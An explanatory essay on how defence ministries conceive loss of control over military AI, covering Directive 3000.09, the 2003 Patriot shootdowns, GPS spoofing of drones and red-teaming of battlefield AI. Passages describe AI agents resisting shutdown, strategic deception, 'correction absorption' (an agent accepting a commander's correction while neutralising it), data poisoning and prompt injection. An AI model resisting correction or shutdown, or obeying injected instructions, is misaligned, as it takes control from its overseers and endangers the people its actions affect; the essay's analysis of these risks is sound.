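# How defence establishments imagine loss of control over military AI

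## What loss of control means to a defence ministry

Loss of control over military AI means that the people with authority over an AI system can no longer direct, correct or stop it. A defence establishment consists of a country's defence ministry and armed forces, along with the officials, legislators and research institutes that regularly advise or oversee them. Defence establishments describe loss of control in directives, doctrine, wargames, speeches and commissioned fiction. Their accounts differ widely, mostly over whether an enemy, a company, the machine or nobody ends up in control.

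### Command, weapons and agents

Armed forces operate through command and control, in which a designated commander exercises authority over forces to carry out a mission. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022), a briefing for members of the US Congress, breaks this into five questions: who commands, which forces, when, where, and how. Authority passes down a chain of command. In the United States, the Army, Navy and other services raise and train units, and separate combatant commands give those units their orders. AI mainly affects the question of how. In 2022 the Pentagon planned to use algorithms to sift sensor data, identify targets and recommend a weapon, which might shorten a process of several days to hours, minutes or even seconds.

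The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which officials usually cite as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The definition includes weapons that an operator watches and can override, as well as weapons that nobody watches. A homing missile that flies at the one ship an operator selected is only "semi-autonomous". The definition doesn't require modern AI, and a fairly simple machine can meet it.

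A large language model is software that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce text of its own. An AI agent is such a model with a goal and access to tools, so that it can plan a series of steps and carry them out. *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, an essay from the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares, illustrates the difference with travel planning, where a generative tool suggests the best time to visit Italy and an agent books the flights. Sahoo (2026) argues in *The Controllability Trap* that agents bring military failures that older automation could not produce. An agent can misread an instruction, which a drone following waypoints cannot do, and it can resist its operator's assessment of what is out there, which a conventional sensor network cannot do.

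Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system that matches people across most or all intellectual work. Official usage is loose. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of the annual U.S. defence policy law, requires the Pentagon to set up a committee on systems that "approach or achieve" AGI and to assess how humans could override them, but does not define AGI.

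### Two meanings of control

Soldiers think of control as something an organisation has. The US Army's doctrine publication *Mission Command* (2019) describes control as regulating forces to accomplish the mission as the commander intended, and lists its elements as direction, feedback, information and communication. An article from Air University, which educates US Air Force officers, describes control more simply as communication that conveys decisions and intent.

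A commander can be in control without subordinates following orders to the letter. The Army prefers orders that state a purpose and leave the method to the subordinate. It traces this approach to Prussian reformers, whose successors expected a junior officer to depart from earlier instructions if the situation demanded it and the commander's intent allowed it. Armies can accept this latitude because subordinates are trained people who share the commander's understanding of the operation, and because a commander who delegates authority still answers for what subordinates do or fail to do. Armies treat a weapon as an instrument, which is under control when it does what the commander intended.

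Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI-safety organisation Apollo Research, studied how safety-critical industries use the phrase "loss of control". They found that American defence documents use it for an adversary gaining control of an autonomous or nuclear weapon, stolen information, mishaps in air combat and interference with command and control. The first version of Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), includes the phrase "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". The machine does not have an aim of its own in any of these uses.

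For AI-safety researchers, control means that people can correct or stop a capable system even if it has aims of its own. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a paper from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, describes loss of control as a state in which the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse outcomes that nobody wanted. A system can have aims in this sense without being conscious or malicious. Training may leave it with an objective slightly different from the one its developers intended. For almost any objective, a system that is good at pursuing it has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it cannot achieve anything once it is off.

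*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes control from alignment, which is whether a system's objectives match those of its developers. People may still control a misaligned system if their safeguards are good enough. The researchers graded 19 studies of behaviours such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". Their main reservation was that results from artificial test settings may not carry over to real use. The studies covered systems available up to mid-2025, so the assessment is well over a year behind the systems now in use.

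The two vocabularies are seldom used together. Project Ploughshares describes AI researchers talking about alignment and reward hacking (a system gaming the measure of its own success) while diplomats talk about norms, accountability and humanitarian law. The difference matters because each meaning of loss of control covers cases that the other misses. If an enemy hijacks a drone, the military has lost control of it, but a human still steers it and can land it at will. An agent might also ignore every correction and still happen to produce the results its commander wanted, which would alarm a safety researcher even though, by the soldier's test, nothing has gone wrong so far.

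It is also unclear how serious a failure must be to count as loss of control. In Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Stix and colleagues propose a scale. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four prominent definitions, and could put an economic cost on only 12. They ranked these by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and arrived at three degrees of loss of control.

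Deviation, the lowest degree of loss of control, causes some harm but is easy to contain. Stix and colleagues give the example of a coding system that wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. Bounded loss of control causes great damage that people can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost, such as when an AI escalates a military conflict into mutual bombing. Eight of the 12 scenarios are Bounded. The other four are Strict loss of control, which is permanent and affects humanity as a whole, up to extinction. The line between Deviation and Bounded is roughly $1.4 billion of losses, a figure that Stix and colleagues adapted from a 2011 US government assessment of national risks.

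The scale is useful for distinguishing a deleted database from the end of the world, but it suits a defence ministry badly. Economic loss has to stand in for both severity and persistence, with the same estimate used for each, so the two axes are in practice one. Stix and colleagues concede that this proxy may be imperfect. A drone killing a dozen soldiers on its own side is the kind of event that the weapons policy of the ministry that owns it exists to prevent. But the drone does far less than $1.4 billion of damage and its unit can ground it the same afternoon, so the event falls in the lowest degree, Deviation, which Stix and colleagues do not count as loss of control.

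### Five ways to lose control

For military purposes, sorting failures by cause is more helpful than sorting them by size. Five failure modes cover most of what defence establishments describe.

| Failure mode | Cause | Who or what holds control afterwards | Obvious remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | An error in the system's design, its use or its fit to the situation | Nobody | Testing, training, narrower use |
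| Adversary takeover | An enemy commands, misleads or corrupts the system | The enemy, wholly or in part | Cybersecurity, protection against tampering, checks on data |
| Machine-speed escalation | Automated systems react to each other, or press people to decide, faster than anyone can judge | Nobody, though commanders keep their formal authority | Built-in pauses, limits on automatic response, contact between the two sides |
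| Autonomous goal pursuit | The system competently pursues an objective its operators did not intend | The system | Better training of the model, monitoring, few permissions, a reliable off switch |
| Supplier denial | A company disables, restricts or alters the system against the user's wishes | The company | Contract terms, a second supplier, a copy the military runs itself |

Two of the modes leave nobody in control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to count them as loss of control anyway. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that people can lose that ability through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. It also holds that control is always relative to somebody. Supplier denial shows this most clearly, because the ministry has lost control to the company, yet a researcher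 worried about rogue AI might well be content that humans are still in control.

### One strike, five explanations

Suppose an armed drone that can identify vehicles on its own destroys a truck belonging to its own side. Investigators have the burnt truck and a flight log as evidence.

They may find a malfunction. The recognition software was trained on summer photographs to spot enemy trucks, and the friendly truck, half covered by snow and netting, looked more like those photographs than like anything on the friendly list. Nobody interfered with the drone or disobeyed an order. Testing in winter would probably have exposed the fault.

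Or the log shows the drone twenty kilometres from its true position because the enemy was broadcasting false navigation signals. The drone's software calculated that it was over enemy ground, where any truck was a legitimate target. This is adversary takeover, even though the enemy never touched the controls. The software worked as its designers intended but on false inputs, so winter photographs would not have helped.

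When escalation happens at machine speed, the investigators may find that every component worked. An enemy swarm triggered the defensive network, the network widened the zone in which drones could attack, and the enemy's systems responded with more launches. Within a minute the operator had forty targets to approve, including the truck, with a second or two for each.

Autonomous goal pursuit requires a more capable AI system, such as an agent that controls the drone and has orders to keep a supply road closed. The commander tells the agent to let a friendly convoy through. The agent acknowledges the order, but its new plan closes the road as firmly as the old one. Sahoo calls this "correction absorption", in which an agent formally accepts a correction while neutralising it. Unlike the drone that mistook a snow-covered truck for an enemy one, this agent identified the convoy correctly.

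In the case of supplier denial, the cause is a company's decision made far from the front. The company runs the drone's recognition software and has fallen out with the ministry over targeting. The day before the strike, it restricted the service in that region, so the drone fell back on an older version with no list of friendly vehicles. The company's engineers meant to withdraw the service, but they did not want the truck destroyed.

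Real cases would be harder to sort by cause. Sahoo gives an illustrative scenario, with invented figures, in which eight surveillance drones watch a river crossing and an adversary feeds them false sensor data about a valuable target. Three of the drones' agents accept the data. When the commander orders them to disregard the target, two comply, and one acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere. The enemy's deception caused this behaviour, but to the commander the machine would seem to have a will of its own. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 also mixes these causes, putting coding errors, jamming and enemy cyberattacks in a single list of reasons a weapon may fail.

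Distinguishing between these failures still matters, because a remedy for one may do little about another or even make it more likely. A radio link for recalling the drone guards against malfunction, but it also gives an enemy something to jam or hijack. A supplier's ability to stop a model remotely guards against autonomous goal pursuit, but it also makes supplier denial possible. Requiring human approval for every shot helps when recognition software is poor, but it does little for an operator who has one minute to review forty requests.

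### What each kind of source can show

Directive 3000.09 binds every part of the Department of Defense and nobody outside it. It requires top officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before anyone may develop or field them. It excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and anything that is not a weapon system, so an agent that only drafts battle plans appears to fall outside it. Such a directive is good evidence of what officials feel obliged to guard against, but not of how often it happens.

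The Department of the Army's *Mission Command* teaches doctrine to commanders, leaders and their staffs, using many historical episodes such as Grant's orders to Sherman in 1864. Doctrine shows how an army wants its officers to think about authority and trust, which may differ from how they behave under pressure.

The Institute for Security and Technology ran two tabletop exercises, or discussion-based wargames, that included elements of a loss-of-control incident. It concluded that there was a gap in knowledge about the consequences. This finding is about people, because a wargame tests its players and the scenario's writers decide what the AI does. The same caution applies where RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government, casts an AI as the attacker.

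A speech may express only one officer's opinion, and a survey collects such opinions without making them policy. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans...* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports on a survey in which dozens of serving and former officials put the odds of people losing control of AI at one in ten or higher. Nearly half of the respondents serve or have served in the Defense Department, but their answers do not commit the Pentagon to anything. Fiction that armed forces commission is even further from policy, because it explores possibilities and can show at most what its sponsors thought worth imagining.

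RAND and other think tanks advise ministries and sometimes influence them, but they do not speak for them. Stix and colleagues quote a RAND definition of loss of control in which human oversight fails to constrain a general-purpose AI. Safety researchers use the term this way, but a reader who assumed the Pentagon did too would misread most of what it has published on autonomous weapons.

Much military planning is classified. The U.S. Congress has allowed the Pentagon's committee on advanced AI to put part of its report, due by 31 January 2027, in a classified annex. Civilian policy can be just as closed. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms on secret...* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the White House was working with AI companies on safety measures that were not public. When a ministry's public documents omit a failure mode, its officials may have overlooked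 it or may be discussing it in private.

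## Malfunction and unintended attacks

The published weapons and AI policies of the United States, Britain and NATO treat loss of control primarily as an engineering failure, in which someone designed a weapon badly, used it badly or sent it into conditions it was not built for. They treat enemy action mostly as another stress that a sound design has to withstand. Their remedies are the ones engineers already use for aircraft: write down what the system should do, test whether it does it, and keep a way to shut it off.

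### What Directive 3000.09 tries to prevent

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, in the 2023 version that now faces another revision, is meant to minimise failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". The term covers the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack, as well as collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Under the directive, failures are therefore judged mainly by what the weapon hits. A drone that ignores its operator but attacks nothing has failed without causing an unintended engagement.

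The definition changed slightly in 2023. The 2012 version, as quoted at the time by the Federation of American Scientists, covered force "resulting in damage to" unintended people or objects, while the 2023 version covers force "against" them. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, worries that the new wording allows a weapon that damages civilian infrastructure without aiming at it. A Pentagon official said at a briefing for civil society groups that the change was meant to broaden the definition. The worry seems overstated, because the revision kept the clause on unacceptable collateral damage.

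A sentence added to the directive in 2023 says that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not achieving the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could reach by never firing. The directive gives no figure for an acceptable level.

Its central design rule requires a weapon to complete its attack within a time, an area and other constraints that match what the commander and operators intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from an operator before continuing. A drone ordered to hunt radars in one valley for thirty minutes would have to turn back or contact its operator once the time ran out or the wind carried it over the ridge. Human Rights Watch counts the geographic limit, which the 2012 version lacked, as an improvement. The rule works only if the weapon can detect that it has reached a limit.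 A clock and a map are enough for time and place, but a misidentified target is harder to detect because the software registers a mistaken identification exactly as it would a correct one.

Designers must also let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to a Congressional Research Service briefing updated in March 2026, people can exercise this judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, without having to steer it by hand. A US government paper of 2018 called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. Human Rights Watch objects that neither version of the directive settles what level is appropriate or who decides. That description is fair, but the 2018 paper suggests that officials wanted this latitude.

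The 2023 revision also removed the 2012 phrase about "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". The official at the briefing said this was partly for technical accuracy and partly because the word "control" had led people to ask how it differed from "judgment". American diplomats have repeatedly objected to the same word in international talks on autonomous weapons. The directive still addresses hijacking, requiring protection against unauthorised parties "interfering with the operation of the system".

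The directive covers only weapons. Four of its exclusions are for fairly simple devices: unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides by hand, mines and unexploded ordnance. Its exclusions for cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons matter far more for AI. An error in software that recommends targets, or in an unarmed drone that supplies images, could lead to the same wrongful strike as an error in the missile.

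### Twelve causes of failure

The glossary of the Department of Defense's directive defines failure as an actual or perceived loss of intended function, or an inability to perform as intended or designed. It then lists twelve causes, counting cyberattacks and supply chain infiltration separately although they share an entry.

| Kind of cause | Causes in the glossary | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | Human error; faulty human-machine interaction | 2 |
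| Technical fault | Malfunctions; communications degradation; software coding errors | 3 |
| Enemy action | Cyberattacks; infiltration of the supply chain; jamming; spoofing; decoys; other countermeasures or actions | 6 |
| Surprise | Unanticipated situations on the battlefield | 1 |

Some of these causes could be classified differently. Communications can degrade because a radio breaks or because an enemy interferes with it, and an error caused by a confusing screen is as much the designer's fault as the operator's. Under any classification, at least half the causes involve an enemy.

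None of the twelve listed causes describes a system pursuing an aim that nobody intended. A coding error comes closest, but an AI system can run on flawless code and still learn the wrong objective in training. The definition is broad enough to cover this case, because an agent with the wrong objective does not perform as intended, and the glossary says that failures may have causes it does not mention. The directive's testing rules also leave room for it by calling for "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", although such behaviour can be as simple as two drones circling each other because each is programmed to follow the other.

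This may reflect the age of the list more than any judgment about AI. The officials who revised the directive in 2023 added a set of AI principles but kept the list of causes that the Federation of American Scientists quoted in 2012, apart from a small rewording of the entry on human-machine interaction.

### Responsibility and the off switch

The Secretary of Defense had adopted those principles in February 2020. They require military AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The "governable" principle deals most directly with loss of control. It requires the department to build AI to fulfil its intended functions, with the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and a way to shut down a system that behaves in unintended ways. The wording refers to AI capabilities in general, so it appears to cover planning software, which the directive's weapons rules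 do not.

Britain's nearest equivalent is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024). NATO members agreed on six similarly worded principles in 2021, and NATO restated them when it revised its AI strategy.

| Source | Human responsibility | Switching systems off |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense | Personnel exercise care and judgment, and remain "responsible for the development, deployment, and use of AI capabilities" | "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior" |
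| UK Ministry of Defence | "Human responsibility for AI-enabled systems must be clearly established", so that someone answers for the results | A system outside acceptable bounds "must be taken out of use until reviewed at the appropriate level" |
| NATO | "clear human responsibility shall apply in order to ensure accountability" | "disengagement or deactivation of systems, when such systems demonstrate unintended behaviour" |

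The British rule on switching off is the most demanding of the three because JSP 936 requires people to withdraw the system, while the American and NATO principles require only the ability to switch it off. JSP 936 also applies well beyond weapons, to image recognition, planning tools and language models that a personnel department uses, and excludes only things like search engines and low-risk office software. It uses the term "meaningful human control", which the American directive does not use, and extends responsibility beyond the operator to others, including the people who chose the training data. But a cover note describes the document as in many ways an "ideal end state", because many of the tools and frameworks it requires are still in development.

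All three policies assume that someone will notice the misbehaviour in time. In a scenario from a 2026 article in The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional discussion, an Australian commander has ninety seconds to authorise a strike recommended by an ally's AI model, and the legal officer has thirty seconds to give advice. The commander doesn't know whether to apply the ally's standard or Australia's, because Australia has not published one for this situation. The article treats the American, British and NATO formulas as "siblings", which share the same law of war but imply different procedures and training. Each formula would make the commander responsible without explaining how to exercise that responsibility in ninety seconds.

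### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a real Patriot crew had even less time. Patriot is an American air and missile defence system that entered service in the early 1980s. Its radar tracks objects in the air, and its computer classifies them. In Iraq it was assigned to stop ballistic missiles, not aircraft, although a battery could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar.

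On 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile. Its criteria for such missiles included their flight path and their failure to answer an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, a radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The flight path criteria were based on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of the threat from Iraq, which made them so broad that a jet coming in to land met them. The Tornado did not answer the IFF challenge because its IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a loss of power, that the cockpit did not display.

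The Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF challenge and got no reply. All coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted type of IFF, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they had no wider picture of the airspace. They had about a minute to decide, and they followed the rules of engagement and fired. The British inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

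On 2 April another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala. CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet* identified the dead pilot as Lieutenant Nathan White, 30. This time the system took the aircraft for a ballistic missile. A press account in the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving automated systems, summarised the findings of US Central Command, the headquarters that ran the war. The battery reported an Iraqi missile to the coordination centre above it, and the people there missed the error and also labelled the jet's track as a missile.

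The inquiries into the loss of the Tornado emphasised different causes. The US Department of Defense's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that Central Command had found no negligence and attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's faulty transponder. The British board named eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot: its classification criteria, rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training, IFF procedures, and "autonomous" operation. By "autonomous", the British inquiry meant that a battery was working without proper links to headquarters, not that its computer decided when to fire. An American Army briefing probably used the word in the same sense when it urged units to avoid "autonomous fire units". Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported that the briefing separately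 recommended operating Patriot manually, not on automatic.

British recommendations included a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure and an IFF check with each aircraft after take-off. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, also wanted better IFF. It recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft, better sharing of information between air-defence systems, and more oversight by Patriot's operators. It had found that the operating procedure was "largely automatic" and that crews were trained to trust the software. This approach would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq Patriot units fired at nine enemy missiles, while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights.

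A fairly reliable system can still kill the wrong people. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units made eleven engagements, of which two, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. Measured against all coalition flights, the error rate was about one in 20,000. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft, so even a very rare misclassification was likely to occur.

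*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the Army Research Laboratory of how the system fitted its users, found that operational tests had revealed misclassified aircraft before the failure. Developers had not fully fixed the problem, and crews had not been warned about it in training. The organisation instead encouraged "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Hawley traced this to what he called undisciplined automation, in which designers automated what they could and left the remaining tasks to the operators, with little study of what those tasks were or whether people could do them. Over 25 years the crew's job gradually shifted from operating the weapon to supervising a computer, and training did not keep up.

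Hawley's account is a reason not to treat human approval as a safeguard in itself. The people who launched the missile at the Tornado acted within their rules. Hawley considered supervision effective only if soldiers really make the firing decision rather than uncritically accept the computer's recommendation. The 2023 directive addresses part of this problem by requiring a display that operators can readily understand and training in the system's limitations. But it exempts many supervised defences against sudden attack from senior review, and a Patriot battery guarding a base seems to qualify.

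Crewed air defences have continued to shoot down friendly aircraft. Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet* reported that the cruiser USS Gettysburg had apparently shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea in December 2024. Both pilots ejected safely. The incident is evidence that identification remains difficult, but the investigation was still open, so it cannot be attributed to automation.

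In a European Defence Agency scenario on human factors, an operator is flying a drone near her own troops, where electronic warfare often cuts the connection. The drone has an autonomous attack mode, but its AI cannot tell friend from foe because both sides use similar equipment and the drone has limited processing power. The interface makes her confirm both the mode and the target, but she still wants to be certain that the mode is off, in case a mistake of hers makes the drone attack her own side. The danger comes from a known limitation of the AI, a lost signal and a possible operator error, and does not require the AI to have goals of its own.

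### Can anyone specify the right behaviour?

A policy built on "unintended behaviour" needs an account of the intended behaviour. Critics of the engineering view mainly argue that nobody can write one in advance for a complicated system in a war. The Patriot missile system is an example, even though people wrote its rules by hand. Its computer correctly applied its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, but the criteria were wrong for Iraq. "Software coding errors", from the directive's list, does not quite describe this failure. Neither does "unanticipated situations", since allied jets were always going to land in Kuwait.

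Machine learning makes the problem worse. In traditional software, engineers break a broad requirement into more detailed ones until they reach individual instructions in the code, and they can trace each instruction back to the requirement it serves. They can't do this at the lowest level of a system that learns from examples, because no engineer wrote the rules it follows. The UK Ministry of Defence acknowledges in JSP 936 that the link between requirements and machine-learning software is often lost, making it difficult to ensure that the software meets them. It also accepts that explaining a single decision in terms people can understand may be impossible.

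The engineers' reply, also found in JSP 936, is that they do not need to specify everything. They can define the conditions in which a system is meant to work, test it throughout those conditions and at their edges, and show that it behaves safely outside them. They can restrict where it operates, for how long and what it may do, so that an error within those restrictions does limited harm. They can also compare it with what it replaces. For example, if people currently plan a convoy's route, software that plans it should carry no greater risk of failure. Under JSP 936, the ministry is not to adopt AI at all where the remaining uncertainty is too great.

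This works well for a weapon with a narrow task. A drone that can fly only over one valley for thirty minutes cannot attack a town fifty kilometres away, whatever its software has learned. The limit does not protect a friendly truck in the same valley, though, so reliable identification still depends on testing. To be 95% confident that a system misidentifies friendly aircraft less than once in a million observations, testers would need about three million independent trials without a mistake. The trials would also have to resemble the war in which the system is used, and Patriot's designers and trainers had prepared for a different war.

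Restrictions also suit some systems better than others. A Patriot battery has one dangerous action, launching a missile, and a commander can forbid it or require approval for it. An agent that drafts orders, requests intelligence and assigns drones can take many actions, most of them harmless on their own. To restrict it the same way, engineers would have to work out beforehand which combinations of actions are dangerous, and so write much of the specification they had hoped to avoid.

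## Takeover by an adversary

An enemy can look for conditions that a weapon's engineers did not anticipate in testing and create them on purpose. Armed forces imagine this kind of loss of control most readily, because it has a culprit with an obvious motive. Soldiers have jammed radios, stolen codes and sent false orders for generations, and defence ministries already employ specialists to prevent such attacks. Countermeasures such as encryption, sealed hardware and checks on suppliers are also familiar, and novels and games have made the scenario well known. It is less obvious which part of a military organisation would deal with a machine that pursued its own aims.

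### Where an enemy could interfere

An enemy could interfere with a military AI system at six main points.

| Point | What the enemy does | What the enemy gains |
|---|---|---|
| Communications link | Blocks it or sends false orders | Cuts the system off from its operator, or commands it |
| Navigation signals | Drowns them out or imitates them | Makes the system lose its way, or draws it somewhere else |
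| Sensors | Presents misleading objects or images | Hides its own forces, or draws fire onto the wrong target |
| Training data | Slips in tainted examples | Plants a weakness in every copy of the model |
| Software updates | Replaces or alters them | Disables or redirects many systems at once |
| Supply chain | Corrupts a component before delivery | Gains access for spying or sabotage that may last for years |

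Interference with links, navigation or sensors happens during a mission and usually ends with it. Tainted data, a false update or a corrupted component can go unnoticed across a whole fleet, so the enemy may need to succeed only once. Such tampering is also harder to trace, because investigators would be comparing the failed system with others that have the same flaw.

The oldest worry is about the communications link between a drone and its operators. The Associated Press quoted an April 2011 report, apparently by scientific advisers to the US Air Force, that described communications links as a "primary target of the adversary" in drone operations. According to the report, even an unsophisticated enemy could build simple jammers that would work over a limited area.

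The best recent evidence comes from interference with satellite navigation. Jamming overwhelms a receiver so that it cannot determine its position, while spoofing imitates satellite signals so that it calculates the wrong position, according to WTOP, a Washington news station. On 23 March 2026 a Ukrainian drone crashed in Lithuania during an attack on a Russian oil terminal, probably because Russian electronic warfare had pushed it off course. *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* (2026), an analysis from the Polish research institute OSW, reports that two days later other drones came down in Latvia and on the chimney of an Estonian power plant. The Estonian Defence Forces' *Romanian fighter jet downed a UAV in Estonian airspace* (2026) describes a similar case on 19 May, when a NATO jet shot down a probably Ukrainian drone amid heavy Russian jamming and spoofing.

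Officials and analysts disagree about whether Russia redirected the drones on purpose. WTOP quoted Lithuania's foreign minister as saying that Russia was "deliberately" redirecting them into Baltic airspace. An analysis from the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, treats the strays as a side effect of Russia defending itself. It notes that relatively few of the hundreds of long-range drones Ukraine had launched towards north-western Russia had strayed. Russia partly took over the drones if it steered them, but if it only scattered them, Ukraine lost control and nobody gained it. The small number of strays suggests scattering more than steering, although Russia could still have steered a few.

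### The drone that landed in Iran

The best-known claim of a hijacking dates from December 2011. On 4 December, Iran announced that it had an American RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealth surveillance drone that the CIA had been flying. Some early Iranian reports said that Iranian forces had shot it down. But the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. drone ‘downed’ by Iran may have been lost over Afghanistan* (2011) then relayed a report from Fars, a semi-official Iranian news agency, that an electronic warfare unit had taken control of the aircraft.

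A fuller Iranian account appeared later that month in The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*. The unnamed engineer said he was working on the captured drone. He said Iranian specialists cut the drone's link to its operators, which left it on autopilot, and then fed it false position data so that it landed in Iran as if at its home base in Afghanistan. He said a difference of a few metres in altitude between the two places explained the damage to its underside.

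American officials rejected this. One told the Associated Press that the drone had malfunctioned and that the Iranians "had nothing to do with it", and another told Fox News that the claim was "ludicrous". They said the drone had lost contact with its controllers and Iran had simply picked it up.

In both accounts, the drone lost its link and came down in Iran more or less intact. They differ over why the link failed and what guided the aircraft afterwards. Outside experts also disagreed. Robert Densmore, a former electronic warfare specialist in the US Navy, told The Christian Science Monitor that redirecting a drone through its GPS was "certainly possible". Ted Beneigh, who studied unmanned aircraft at an American university, told the Associated Press that it was "highly unlikely", because the RQ-170 would have used military signals with classified codes.

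The condition of the aircraft is the best argument for Iran's version, since American officials had not explained how a drone that malfunctioned at altitude could reach the ground nearly whole. But the detailed story comes from one anonymous engineer, and Iran's first account was different. Each government also had a reason to prefer its own version, since Iran wanted to look capable and the United States did not want to look vulnerable. Jamming a link is much easier than imitating protected military signals, so Iran may have caused the loss of contact without guiding the landing. This explanation would fit most of the known facts, although neither government offered it.

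Even if the engineer was right, nobody in Iran flew the drone, because its own autopilot landed it using false information.

### What the Pentagon requires

The Pentagon issued the first version of Directive 3000.09 less than a year after the RQ-170 came down. The directive would not have covered that aircraft, because it was unarmed and the CIA is not part of the Department of Defense.

For the weapons it covers, the Department of Defense's 2023 directive treats hijacking and unintended attacks almost as a pair, mentioning them together in eight passages across its rules for design, testing, approval and monitoring. Four of the eight require monitoring to provide confidence that a weapon will "continue to avoid unintended engagements and resist interference by unauthorized parties". The amount of protection depends on how much harm either event could do, so a missile battery would need stronger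 safeguards than a device that dazzles cameras.

The directive requires cybersecurity, repeated cyber testing and anti-tamper mechanisms, which make hardware and software difficult to open, alter or copy. Weapons that use AI must also be resilient "against adversarial attacks and spoofing". Testers must assume that the enemy will adapt to the weapon with practical countermeasures. If the expected countermeasures change substantially, a weapon that needed senior review may need it again, even if nobody has altered the weapon.

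Testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon's algorithms on new data. This helps defence, because an enemy who finds a way to fool the software will keep using it until someone changes the code. But a fast route for updates is also attractive to an intruder. The directive requires both rapid reprogramming and protection against interference, and designers must work out how to reconcile them.

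The phrase "unauthorized parties" covers an enemy technician or a criminal, but it hardly describes an AI model that the ministry itself bought, approved and installed in a weapon. If such a model pursued the wrong objective, the directive's rules on unintended behaviour would apply, but its rules against intruders mostly would not.

### Attacks on models and agents

Much less is known about attacks on the AI itself than about jamming. *SABER*, a programme page from the Pentagon research agency DARPA, says researchers first showed in 2014 that someone who controls an AI system's input can manipulate the system. Later work covered tainted training data, physical patches that help an object evade recognition, and the theft of models. But researchers mostly tested these attacks in simulations or carefully controlled settings. The page says that nobody had demonstrated them in operational settings,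 and that the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown".

In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), Nathaniel Bastian, who manages the SABER programme, said that the Pentagon had no well-developed capability for checking AI systems already in the field. The 24-month programme is building a red team, a group that plays the enemy to expose weaknesses. In realistic exercises, the team will attack autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that could enter service within one to three years. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* reports that the defence company BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract for the work, which combines attacks on AI with cyberattacks and electronic warfare.

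Bastian worried most about how an enemy might combine such attacks. A painted patch might fail on its own because the drone looks at the vehicle from several angles, but it might work if jamming had already forced the drone to rely on a single camera. Laboratory results may therefore understate the danger of combined attacks, even if the ideal conditions in the laboratory lead them to overstate the danger of a single one.

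An enemy can also attack an AI agent through the text it reads. If the enemy hides instructions in an email or a web page, the agent may follow them as if they came from its user. Security specialists call this prompt injection. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) includes it among many risks. Six security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain wrote the document, including the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon.

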